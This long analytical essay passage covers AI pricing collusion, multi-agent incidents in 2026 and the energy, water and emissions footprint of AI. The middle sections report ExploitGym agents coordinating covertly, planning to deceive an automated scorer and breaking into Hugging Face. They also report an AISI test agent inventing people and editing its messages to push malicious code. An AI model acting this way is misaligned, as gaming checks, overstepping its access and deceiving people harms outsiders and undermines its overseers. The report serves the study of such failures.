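The trading programs failed because they reacted badly to one another. Pricing programs can adapt to one another so well that customers pay higher prices.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Each program kept a table that scored every price it could charge, given the sellers' prices in the previous round. It usually chose the price with the highest score but sometimes tried another at random, and it adjusted the scores based on the resulting profits. The programs could not communicate and nobody told them to cooperate, but they still learned to charge well above the competitive price.

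When the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round, its rival cut its own price in response, and both then gradually returned to the high price. This reaction makes undercutting unprofitable. Suppose two sellers each earn 100 a day when both charge the high price and 60 when both charge the low one, and a seller that undercuts the other earns 150 for a day. If the rival responds with two days of low prices, the seller that undercut earns 150 + 60 + 60 = 270 over three days, compared with 300 if it had kept its price high. A program that has tried both will come to give the high price a higher score, even though it has no concept of a cartel.

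The simulated market was very simple, and the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn. Evidence from German petrol stations suggests that something similar can happen in real markets. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied German stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Margins rose at stations that adopted it, but only if they had competitors nearby. Where two or three stations shared a local market, margins rose only if all of them adopted it. If the software had only made each station more efficient, a station that adopted it alone should have gained too. The evidence is strong but indirect, because the researchers had to infer which stations used the software from sudden changes in their pricing.

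Sellers that run on language models don't need such long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had competing copies of GPT-4 set prices, and the copies quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. The models' written plans suggested that they were avoiding a price war. In 2026, the testing company Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 openly proposed common prices to its competitors in a simulated vending-machine business.

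The sellers in these examples cooperate successfully with each other. They avoid a costly price war, and they punish defection briefly before cooperating again. But their customers would want a price war. Collusion, meaning cooperation among some parties at the expense of others, is therefore a serious problem for the claim that more cooperative machines would be better for everyone.

### The attack on Hugging Face

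In July 2026, several hundred AI agents cooperated in an attack on a real company. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit weaknesses in software. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent was given a program with a known flaw and told to use that flaw to obtain a hidden piece of text. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) uses the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct what happened next. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

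OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs in ExploitGym are impossible to break into using the intended flaw. One agent with an impossible task discovered that it could leave messages in a software store that all the agents used, and it asked for help. Within hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages. About 1,200 eventually took part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents that joined the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

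While trying to pass their test, the agents soon found a way to calculate the hidden text without using the flaw, but they expected an automatic scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for not using it. They tried to work out how to deceive the scorer, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for information about how the scorer worked. The scorer did not read transcripts. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have achieved a perfect score by submitting the answers they already had.

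The agents were looking for answers to the test, as Fortune (2026) had earlier reported, but this was apparently not their main aim. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records. Sixty-six sought shared infrastructure or login details more generally, which are instrumental goals of the kind that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted. An AI model made these classifications, and the investigators did not have time to check them in detail.

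One agent with a large computing budget assigned tasks to many others, which often passed parts of those tasks on to others. The agents developed conventions for claiming a task, asking others to wait and vetoing a plan, and they later began signing messages cryptographically to prevent impersonation. They did not always coordinate well. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came.

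Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, so that the others could learn about the scorer. When one hesitated, another urged it to keep its promise because the results would help hundreds of agents. Wijk and colleagues saw little of the free-riding that some reasoning models showed in the public goods experiments. One OpenAI researcher pointed out that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain situations, which may partly explain their cooperation.

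Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One refused to take part, another avoided shutting down the company's machines, and a third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack joined in. A handful considered alerting a human, but none did.

The agents gained administrator control over parts of Hugging Face's internal systems, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, but the company found no sign that they had altered public models or datasets. Most of the agents stopped on 12 July, probably because something outside their control ended their runs, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

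OpenAI could have prevented much of this. According to its technical report, agents were already using the software store to communicate in May, and they caused an outage in early July. OpenAI then erased the old messages and resumed testing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

The outside investigation has important limits. Its three authors spent six days at OpenAI and could not question the internal model. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the material, even though agents running on that model had joined the attack, and they cannot rule out that it misled them. Their remit did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to answer that question, among others, after such incidents.

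### The British tests

Later in July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents it was testing had also acted against outsiders. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the internet, spread across 10 of the runs. The breakdown below follows from AISI's figures for each model.

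| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to pressure the project's volunteer maintainer, and when someone challenged it, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

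AISI concludes that the agents did this to complete their task. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made it look as if no permitted solution existed. But an agent also overstepped in some runs where it had everything it needed, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation. AISI had given the agents open internet access, switched off the developers' filters against hacking, and not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. It doesn't yet know how far the agents understood that the people they targeted were real.

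One Mythos 5 agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them, so the nine runs with Mythos 5 were not independent failures. Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity. The gap between Mythos 5 and the other models is therefore less certain than it appears in the table.

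### Coordination that works

Automated systems also prevent a great deal of harm. Airliners carry collision-avoidance systems. When two aircraft come too close, their systems coordinate to instruct one crew to climb and the other to descend. In 2002, over Überlingen in Germany, the systems gave two crews safe instructions. One crew descended as instructed. The other was instructed to climb but obeyed an air traffic controller who told it to descend. The aircraft collided and 71 people died.

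Power stations can coordinate without exchanging messages. When demand for electricity exceeds supply, the frequency of the whole grid drops slightly. Automatic controllers at many stations detect the drop and raise the stations' output, which keeps the power on while human operators find a longer-term solution. Online marketplaces such as eBay use software to help buyers and sellers settle disputes before any employee gets involved.

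Wikipedia's bots also cooperated on a large scale. In March 2013, after Wikipedia had moved some of its links to a central database, a bot called Addbot removed the old copies, which other bots had added to almost 147,000 pages. The bot's owner had asked for approval and published his plans, and the removal took 20 days. By a simple count of reverts, this would be the largest bot war on record, but Geiger and Halfaker consider it one of the best examples of a well-coordinated bot operation.

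These systems have narrow tasks, and the people who run them agree on what counts as success, as airlines do about avoiding collisions. In such cases, machines can clearly coordinate faster and more reliably than people. These examples are much weaker evidence about agents that can choose their own methods and work for owners with opposed interests.

### What rate of harm does the record support?

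Even for a single incident, the share of agents that did harm depends on which agents we count. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face. That is 3.5% of all the agents if OpenAI launched 20,000, and 58% of the 1,200 that used the message board. Of the agents active on the board during the attack, over 90% took part. The 3.5% figure is low mostly because few agents found the board, so it doesn't show that the other 96.5% would have refused.

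AISI's tests give a clearer measure of how often agents overstep, which they did in 8% of all runs and 21% of those with Mythos 5. But these were hacking tests with the usual filters switched off, and AISI has no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. The rate is probably much lower for everyday tasks such as booking travel or tidying a spreadsheet. Nobody appears to have given human security testers the same challenges, so it's unclear whether people would have behaved better.

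The rate of serious incidents in ordinary use is unknown, because we have no good way to tell what share of them becomes public. Suppose companies run 100 million agent tasks in a year and ten serious incidents become public. If those were all the incidents, the rate would be one in 10 million tasks. If only one incident in a thousand became public, the rate would be one in 10,000.

Incidents often come to light through luck or the victim's own efforts. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. AISI noticed its problem because data was leaving its systems through a network that hides where traffic comes from. A less conspicuous agent might have gone unnoticed in either case. However, reports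 and news coverage focus on dramatic failures and leave out millions of uneventful tasks.

Some harm never counts as an incident. When two pricing programs adapt to each other and drivers pay slightly too much for petrol as a result, the drivers have nothing to report, but their total loss could still be larger than the loss from a major break-in.

### Goals, interaction and human set-up

These failures differ in what would have prevented them. The Wikipedia loops came mainly from interaction between bots. Mathbot and FrescoBot would each have worked well alone, and a small change to one of them ended the problem. The flash crash also depended on interaction, because the selling program sped up in response to other programs' trades. But a person had given that program a rule that ignored price, and a simple price limit would probably have made the crash much milder.

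Prices are high because the pricing programs pursue profit and interact with each other. The owners want that profit, so they have no reason to fix the programs. Only an outsider, such as a competition authority, has both a reason and the power to intervene. Intervening is difficult when the programs never exchange messages, because competition law usually depends on finding an agreement.

The way people set up the agents contributed heavily to both incidents in July 2026. OpenAI gave its agents impossible tasks and, even after earlier warnings, left them a way to communicate. AISI gave its agents open internet access without monitoring designed to watch the tests live. Better isolation would probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and tighter network controls would have prevented most of what AISI's agents did.

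However, isolating the agents would not have changed what they were willing to do. Many of those that attacked Hugging Face recognised that they were exceeding their instructions and continued, and an agent in AISI's tests deceived real people without being told to. These are failures of the agents' goals, or at least of how much weight they gave to anything besides the task. Interaction then made the attack on Hugging Face much larger. Wijk and colleagues believe that the agents together achieved results that no single agent of similar ability could have, even one that ran for a long time. Making the agents more cooperative with one another would not have protected Hugging Face, and it might have led the one agent that refused to take part to join the attack.

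## What AI uses and saves today

Much of the harm AI agents do goes unnoticed, which makes it hard to count. Companies rarely publish how much of their electricity goes to AI, so that is hard to count too, even though somebody pays for every kilowatt-hour. The best totals are for whole data centres, the buildings of servers that run AI as well as email, video, banking and other online services.

The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimates that data centres consumed 415 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2024. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* gives 485 TWh for 2025 and projects 950 TWh for 2030. The agency's World Energy Outlook 2026 has since raised the 2030 figure to 1,000 TWh, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The table compares these figures with the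 IEA's totals for world electricity consumption, which come from Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030*.

| Year | Data centres (TWh) | World (TWh) | Data centres' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 485 | 28,200 | 1.7% |
| 2030, earlier projection | 950 | 33,600 | 2.8% |
| 2030, latest projection | 1,000 | 33,600 | 3.0% |

Some sources give a smaller share because they divide by all the electricity generated, including the part that never reaches customers. Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026) puts generation in 2025 at 32,402 TWh, which would make the share 1.5%.

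Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025, while total electricity use grew by 3%, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The world's electricity use is likely to grow by 5,400 TWh by 2030, but data centres account for less than a tenth of that growth. Factories, air conditioners and electric cars account for much more of it.

AI's own share is less certain. The IEA tracks AI-focused data centres, whose consumption rose by 50% in 2025 and should triple by 2030. The newer outlook attributes about 75% of the total increase to them. If tripling adds three quarters of the 465 TWh increase in the earlier projection, these sites used about 175 TWh in 2025, or a little over a third of the total. This estimate is rough because it combines two forecasts and because ordinary data centres also run some AI.

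### Emissions and local grids

In 2025, the IEA estimated that data centres emit 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, according to TRT World's *AI-driven data centres to double power use by 2030, IEA says*. That was about 0.4% of the global total of 41.6 billion tonnes. At the time, the agency expected data centres' emissions to reach 300 million tonnes by 2035. It has since raised that forecast to about 350 million, or 2% of the electricity sector's emissions.

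According to the latest outlook, emissions will rise by 70% by 2030, Biswas reports in *US, China lead AI expansion*. That would take them from 180 million tonnes to just over 300 million, five years earlier than the agency expected in 2025. Emissions grow more slowly than electricity use because the power supply is getting cleaner, but the extent varies by country. By 2030, coal will probably supply about half the electricity for AI data centres in China and gas about 60% in the United States, while renewables will supply nearly 70% in the European Union.

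Data centres use a small share of the world's electricity but can use a large share of a local grid's. According to the IEA (2025), one large data centre uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, and the largest announced would use as much as 5 million households. In Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland, developers plan far more capacity than the grids can currently support at peak times, though they will not build all of it. AI data centres are also hard for grids to supply because their servers' load can change by more than half of its rated capacity within a second.

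Semafor's *Global electricity demand to surge through 2030, report finds* (2026) attributes about half of the growth in US electricity demand this decade to data centres. It also reports that US coal use rose in 2025, partly because the government delayed the closure of coal plants to meet this demand. Some developers build their own gas-fired power stations to avoid waiting for a grid connection. To supply a data centre reliably, they must install 30% to 70% more generating equipment than the site needs.

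TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030* reports that the IEA finds no consistent link between data centres and higher electricity prices. A new data centre can lower everyone's bills if the grid has spare capacity, because it helps to pay the grid's fixed costs. But bills can rise if the grid needs new lines and power stations and the data centre doesn't pay for them.

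### How a footprint is built up

The chips that calculate an AI system's answer use only part of the electricity needed to produce it. In *Measuring the Environmental Impact of Delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured the median energy use of text prompts to Google's Gemini apps in May 2025.

| Where the energy went | Watt-hours (Wh) per prompt |
|---|---|
| AI chips | 0.14 |
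| Ordinary processors and memory | 0.06 |
| Machines idling in reserve | 0.02 |
| Cooling and other overheads | 0.02 |
| **Total** | **0.24** |

Counting only busy AI chips would have given a figure of 0.10 Wh per prompt. Google's data centers are also unusually efficient. Cooling and other overheads add about 9% to the energy their servers use, compared with an industry average of roughly 55%. In an average data center, the same prompt would use about 0.34 Wh.

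The world's data centres can now draw about 120 gigawatts, according to TechRadar. If they did so all year, they would use about 1,050 TWh, more than twice what they used in 2025. Part of the gap exists because operators fill new buildings with servers gradually, and part because they hold some capacity back for busy hours and breakdowns.

Training a model also takes energy before anyone can use it. Meta reports that training Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model released in 2024, took 30.8 million hours on chips rated at 700 watts. At full power, that is about 21.6 million kilowatt-hours. This would add 21.6 Wh to each answer if the model gave a billion answers, or 90 times the energy of Google's median prompt, but only 0.02 Wh if it gave a trillion. Developers rarely publish how many answers a model gives before they replace it, or how much energy they spend on failed experiments, so outsiders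 can't reliably calculate how much energy training adds to each answer.

The remaining emissions come from manufacturing. Nvidia estimates that making a board with eight of its H100 chips causes about 1,300 kilograms of emissions, or roughly 160 per chip. The IEA's figures for 2024 imply that each kilowatt-hour a data centre uses causes about 430 grams. At that rate, running one such chip at full power for a year causes about 2,700 kilograms, far more than making it does. But with very clean electricity, at 50 grams per kilowatt-hour, a year of use causes only about 300 kilograms, and manufacturing is a large part of the total. These figures don't include making the rest of the server or constructing the building.

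### What developers report per query

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in 2025 that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh of electricity and about 0.3 millilitres of water. He did not explain how the company measured this. Google reports 0.26 millilitres of water and 0.03 grams of emissions for its median prompt. The French developer Mistral reported 45 millilitres of water and 1.14 grams of emissions for a one-page answer from its Large 2 model.

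The companies' figures are for different models and answer lengths, and they also count different things. Google counts the water that cools its data centres, while Mistral's life-cycle analysis also includes water that others use upstream, for example to generate electricity. Google also takes the clean power it buys into account when it calculates its emissions. At 430 grams per kilowatt-hour, its 0.24 Wh would cause about 0.1 grams of emissions, three times what it reported.

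Google's figure also leaves out training, the networks that carry the answer, and the user's device. It doesn't cover images or video. A median is a poor guide to total use, because it doesn't reflect how much energy the heaviest requests use. If one request in a hundred used 1,000 times as much energy as the rest, the median would stay at 0.24 Wh, but the average would be about 2.6 Wh.

Short text queries, however, use little energy. The IEA calculates that handling every conventional internet search as a simple AI text query would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use now. It also finds that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Google reports that the energy used by its median prompt fell 33-fold in 12 months. But according to the IEA, generating video, reasoning at length and working as an agent can take hundreds or thousands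 of times more energy than simple text.

### From one query to a year of an agent

Sending 15 short prompts a day, at 0.24 Wh each, uses about 1.3 kWh a year, which is less than many people use in a week to boil water.

An agent that works around the clock and calls its model every 30 seconds makes just over a million calls a year. At 0.24 watt-hours each, those calls would use about 250 kilowatt-hours. But an agent's calls usually use more energy than a short question, because the model processes the instructions, earlier steps and tool results each time. If each call uses ten times as much energy, the agent uses about 2,500 kilowatt-hours a year. The average person worldwide uses around 3,400 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, including their share of what factories and offices use.

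Cooling would take about 2,700 litres of water at Google's ratio of water to electricity. The agent would cause about 1.1 tonnes of emissions at 430 grams per kilowatt-hour.

The tenfold factor is an assumption. With a factor of three, the agent would use about 760 kilowatt-hours, and with a factor of 30, about 7,600. Developers have published very little about how much energy agents use, although agents are a fast-growing use of AI and one of the most energy-intensive. The example also leaves out the energy used by the computers that run the agent's tools.

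### Water, metals and electronic waste

Data centres often evaporate water to cool their servers, which uses less electricity than mechanical chillers. The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimated that US data centres consumed about 66 billion litres of water directly in 2023, and that generating their electricity consumed nearly 800 billion more.

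The IEA's 2025 report, by contrast, put the water consumption of all the world's data centres at about 560 billion litres, including the water consumed in generating their electricity. The American total cannot be larger than the world's, so the two estimates must be based on different methods. Much of the gap probably depends on how much of the evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs analysts attribute to electricity generation.

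Company reports are more reliable but cover less. Google reported consuming about 8.1 billion gallons (31 billion litres) of water in 2024, mostly in data centres. No one has measured AI's total water use worldwide. Even 560 billion litres would be only about 0.014% of the fresh water that people withdraw each year, but a world total is a poor measure of the effect on a dry town that shares a river or aquifer with one large site.

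Most figures on metal use are estimates. The IEA's 2025 report estimated data centres' demand for critical minerals, which NS Energy's *Energy and AI* describes as a first. By 2030, data centres could need copper and silicon equal to about 2% of current world use, rare earths equal to over 3%, and gallium, a metal used in power electronics, equal to 11%. These figures cover all data centres, and developers say little about the metals in particular AI systems. Mistral is an exception, but it reports only a single index of how much its model depletes scarce resources, which doesn't show how much copper or gallium the servers contain.

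The amount of electronic waste from AI is similarly uncertain. Wang, Zhang and colleagues projected in *E-waste challenges of generative artificial intelligence* (2024) that AI servers would produce 1.2 to 5 million tonnes in total from 2020 to 2030. The world threw away 62 million tonnes of electronics in 2022 alone, according to the UN's Global E-waste Monitor. The projection for AI servers depends on how many companies buy and how soon they replace them. Measuring the waste would require operators to publish how many AI servers they scrap and what happens to them, which they rarely do.

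### A person or a machine at the same task

AI may still use fewer resources than a person who does the same work. Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case for this in *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI than for humans*. They assumed that a person writes 300 words an hour, so a 250-word page takes 50 minutes. They counted all of the writer's emissions during that time, including those from home, travel and food, which came to about 1,400 grams for an average American and 180 grams for an average Indian. For AI, they counted the energy for each query plus a share of the training.

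"The Carbon Emissions of Writing and Illustrating Are Lower for AI than for Humans" (2024) concludes that AI produces 130 to 1,500 times less emissions per page than a human writer, and 310 to 2,900 times less per image than a human illustrator. It studied systems that are now old, such as an early version of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E 2. The paper acknowledges that it does not count the rebound effect or the loss of human jobs, and that AI cannot replace people in every task.

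Critics objected that a writer keeps eating, heating a home and travelling even when an AI writes the page. Tomlinson and colleagues also made a narrower comparison that largely avoids this objection. They estimated that running a laptop for as long as a person needs to write the page causes 27 grams of emissions, still about 20 times their figure for the AI system.

Later studies found smaller gaps or reversed the result. In *Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models* (2024), Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues compared people with Llama-3-70B on energy, carbon, water and cost. The human impact was 40 to 150 times the model's for an American writer and 3.4 to 16 times for an Indian writer. A 2025 comparison in *Scientific Reports* used programming problems with checkable answers. GPT-4 caused several times the emissions of a human programmer, partly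 because it had to keep correcting its mistakes. The earlier comparisons counted a page of prose as finished even if somebody had to rewrite it.

The result depends heavily on how much energy use one counts as the human's. The table gives the energy for a page that takes 50 minutes, counted in four ways. The last row uses the average person's 2,300 watts of primary energy.

| Charged to the writer | Energy per page |
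|---|---|
| Only the extra energy of writing by hand instead of resting | Close to 0 |
| A 75-watt laptop | 63 Wh |
| The laptop and the body's own 100 watts | 146 Wh |
| A full share of the world's energy use | About 1,900 Wh |

Suppose a person makes ten attempts with a chatbot, each using 0.24 Wh, and spends ten minutes at the same laptop writing prompts and correcting the result. The total is about 15 Wh, most of it for the laptop. That is less energy than typing the page alone would use, but more than writing it by hand. If the person instead used an agent that took 1,000 times as much energy as one prompt, the agent would use 240 Wh. That is more than the 63 Wh the laptop uses when the person types the page alone, but far less than the full share of 1,900 Wh. One can therefore conclude from the same measurements that AI uses more energy or less, depending on the comparison.

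The effect on the world's resource use depends on what changes when the machine takes over the writing. The writer still uses energy during the 40 minutes she saves. If she spends them writing another page on the same laptop, the result is a second page and slightly more electricity use. If she drives ten kilometres instead, the car may burn more than 5,000 Wh of petrol, far more than she saved on the page. If the machine allows her employer to close a heated office or cancel a flight, the saving could be large.

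Counting all of a writer's consumption toward the page she writes would be right only if she stopped consuming altogether when AI replaced her. That would happen under Dietrich's proposal that machines should succeed humanity, but not when an office buys a chatbot. It is also inconsistent to count the writer's home and food but leave out those of the engineers who build and maintain the AI system.

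### Savings that somebody has measured

The most convincing savings come from AI that controls physical equipment. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) let a learning system run the cooling at two commercial sites. It used about 9% less energy than the existing controls at one site and 13% less at the other, while keeping to the same comfort and safety limits. Google reported in 2016 that AI had cut the energy used to cool its data centres by up to 40%, but the company measured this at its own sites and had an interest in the result.

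In 2023, Google and American Airlines used AI forecasts on 70 test flights to avoid air where planes leave long-lasting contrails, which are cloud trails that trap heat. The flights produced 54% fewer contrails, measured by length, but those that changed altitude burned about 2% more fuel. The trial is evidence that AI can reduce warming from flights, but not that it can reduce their energy use.

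These are measured results, but they don't show how much AI saves worldwide. The companies chose the sites and routes, and AI would save less in a building with modern controls than in one with poor controls. An engineer might also have found some of the same savings without AI.

### Savings that might be possible

Models of widespread AI adoption produce much larger estimates. The IEA estimates that well-documented uses of AI could save over 13 exajoules of energy by 2035, or 3% of global final energy consumption, if the barriers to adopting them were overcome. Data centres are projected to use 1,000 TWh, or 3.6 exajoules, in 2030, so the potential saving is more than three times as large. In energy-intensive industries, better control of production could cut energy costs by 3 to 10 percentage points.

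These savings depend heavily on overcoming barriers. In the IEA's survey, energy companies named a lack of digital skills as the biggest obstacle. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that open-data policies cover only 10% of the world's electricity consumption, which leaves developers short of the data they need. Data centres use their electricity whether or not these savings happen. The IEA also expects faster economic growth from AI to raise energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035, which could cancel the savings.

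Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Green and intelligent: the role of AI in the climate transition*. They estimate that AI could cut emissions from electricity, meat and dairy, and cars by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035. They expect AI and data centres to cause 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes of emissions, so the net effect would be a large reduction. The IEA's 2025 report estimated a much smaller cut, 1.4 billion tonnes, from widespread adoption of existing AI applications in the energy system.

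Part of the difference comes from food, since up to 3 billion tonnes of Stern and colleagues' total depends on AI helping to make meat and dairy substitutes so good and cheap that many people switch to them. Another 1.8 billion depends on getting more out of wind and solar power. Both seem possible, but Stern and colleagues credit AI with changes that also need farmers, factories, grid operators and willing customers.

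AI's work on new materials is even further from a measured saving. In 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had predicted 380,000 stable crystals, some of which might be useful in batteries or solar cells. The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. A predicted crystal saves no energy until somebody can make it cheaply and put it into a product that replaces a worse one.

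AI also helps companies find and extract oil and gas. In 2019, ExxonMobil said that Microsoft's cloud and data tools, including machine learning, could help raise its output in the Permian Basin by as much as 50,000 barrels a day by 2025. Burning that much oil would cause about 8 million tonnes of emissions a year, over 4% of the emissions the IEA attributed to all data centres. ExxonMobil's figure was a projection for one company in one region. The net increase would be smaller if the extra oil displaced production elsewhere, but those other producers can use the same tools.

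## Whether smarter machines would use less in total

The savings companies have measured so far come from particular buildings and flights. Mo Gawdat and James Lovelock had more general reasons to expect advanced AI to do little harm to the planet. Gawdat thinks intelligence by its nature avoids waste, while Lovelock thought machines would need living things to keep the Earth cool.

### Gawdat's minimum energy principle

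Gawdat made his argument in a podcast interview with Steven Bartlett, transcribed in The Singju Post's *The Next 15 Years Will Be Hell Before We Get To Heaven!* (2025). He starts from entropy, the tendency of things to fall into disorder, as when an untrimmed garden becomes a jungle. He thinks the role of intelligence is to bring order, and that smarter beings try to do so with "minimum waste and minimum resources". For example, a founder who can build a business for $200,000 will not spend $1 million on it. Gawdat concludes that a superintelligent AI would not destroy ecosystems or kill a million people, because doing so would waste energy, explosives, money and people.

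Gawdat calls this the minimum energy principle, but in physics that term means, roughly, that under certain conditions a system settles into its state of lowest energy, as a ball settles at the bottom of a bowl. It doesn't predict how much energy an intelligent being will use. Creating order usually takes energy. Keeping a garden trimmed takes work, for example, and the jungle that replaces an untrimmed garden is the kind of ecosystem he wants to protect.

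Some people draw almost the opposite lesson from physics. The Great Simplification's *Behavioral Thermodynamics Part 1* (2025) describes the "maximum power principle", according to which systems organise themselves to use whatever energy is available and build structures that capture more. This generalisation is disputed, so it doesn't settle the matter either.

The everyday part of Gawdat's argument is more convincing, since capable agents do avoid paying more than they have to. But whether something counts as waste depends on who pays for it. If the cheapest site for a factory is a forest that nobody owns, an agent that minimises its own costs will cut the forest down. Avoiding waste on each project also doesn't limit the number of projects, since the founder who saves $800,000 can use it to start four more businesses.

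Gawdat himself expects consumption to be almost unlimited. He would give billionaires more yachts if they agreed not to harm others, because "it costs nothing to make yachts when robots are making everything". In his interview with Info-Tech Research Group, he predicts that the cost of energy will fall towards zero. But if energy cost nothing, an agent that minimised its costs would have no reason to use less of it.

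### How efficiency can raise the total

In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient, because cheaper steam power made engines worth using for more purposes. Economists call the part of an efficiency saving lost to increased consumption the rebound effect. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* distinguishes a direct effect, in which people use more of the service that became cheaper, from an indirect one, in which they use more of other things. If the rebound is 100%, the whole saving disappears. Above 100%, total energy use rises, which economists call backfire or the Jevons paradox.

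How large the direct effect is depends on elasticity, a measure of how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose efficiency rises by a factor *f*, so that each task needs 1/*f* of the energy, and the price falls in step. If demand has elasticity *e*, people buy *f*^*e* times as many tasks. Total energy use therefore changes by a factor of

*f*^*e* × 1/*f* = *f*^(*e* − 1)

For a tenfold gain in efficiency, this gives:

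| Elasticity | Tasks done | Total energy | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times | 0.1 times | 0% |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 0.3 times | 24% |
| 1 | 10 times | 1 times | 100% |
| 1.3 | 20 times | 2 times | 211% |

Greater efficiency thus reduces energy use if the elasticity is below one and increases it if the elasticity is above one. Across a whole economy, it usually seems to save some energy. *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles* (2025) cites a simulation in which every sector became 5% more efficient. Energy use fell by 3.5% in the short run and 2.5% in the long run, so the rebound offset 30% and then 50% of the expected saving. Rebound can grow because people need time to find new uses for something cheaper.

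The formula assumes that the price falls as fast as the energy per task. If electricity made up only a tenth of the price of an AI service and everything else cost the same, a tenfold energy saving would lower the price by just 9%. Even with an elasticity of 1.3, total energy use would drop to about 11% of its old level. But most advances that save energy in AI, such as better chips and smaller models, also let each chip do more work, which lowers the other costs too and makes the rebound larger.

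### What buyers of AI have done

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found that AI models as capable as the best of 2023 had become about 1,000 times cheaper. They also estimated how buyers respond to price, mainly using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. Buyers pay by the token, a word or part of a word.

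Demirer and colleagues' most credible estimate uses daily changes in different providers' prices for the same model, and it gives a price elasticity of demand just above one. Some of that response comes from customers switching to a cheaper provider, which doesn't increase total use. The elasticity for the whole market is therefore probably below one, and Demirer and colleagues conclude that a Jevons paradox is unlikely in the short run.

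The long-run effect on total energy use is still uncertain, because a small difference in the elasticity of demand matters a great deal when the price falls a thousandfold. If energy per task fell as far as the price, an elasticity of 0.9 would halve total energy use, and an elasticity of 1.1 would double it. No existing study can measure long-run elasticity that precisely.

Other estimates vary widely. *State of AI* (2026) compares the prices and use of many models on OpenRouter, where a 10% lower price goes with only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. This comparison probably understates the effect of price, because better models tend to cost more and also attract more users.

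A sudden discount avoids this problem, but it can also draw customers from competitors. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that it would cut the price of its cheapest new model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by roughly 80%, as Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use of Luna on the marketplace rose 13.8-fold during a discount that lasted until mid-August. But most of the market share that OpenAI's discounted models gained came from other developers. Such switching moves work from one company's servers to another's, so the 13.8-fold rise is weak evidence about total energy use.

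*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports a market-wide elasticity above one and calls this an empirical validation of the Jevons paradox. But the result comes from a simulated market in which the price falls by half, so it illustrates the paper's theory and is not evidence of what real buyers do.

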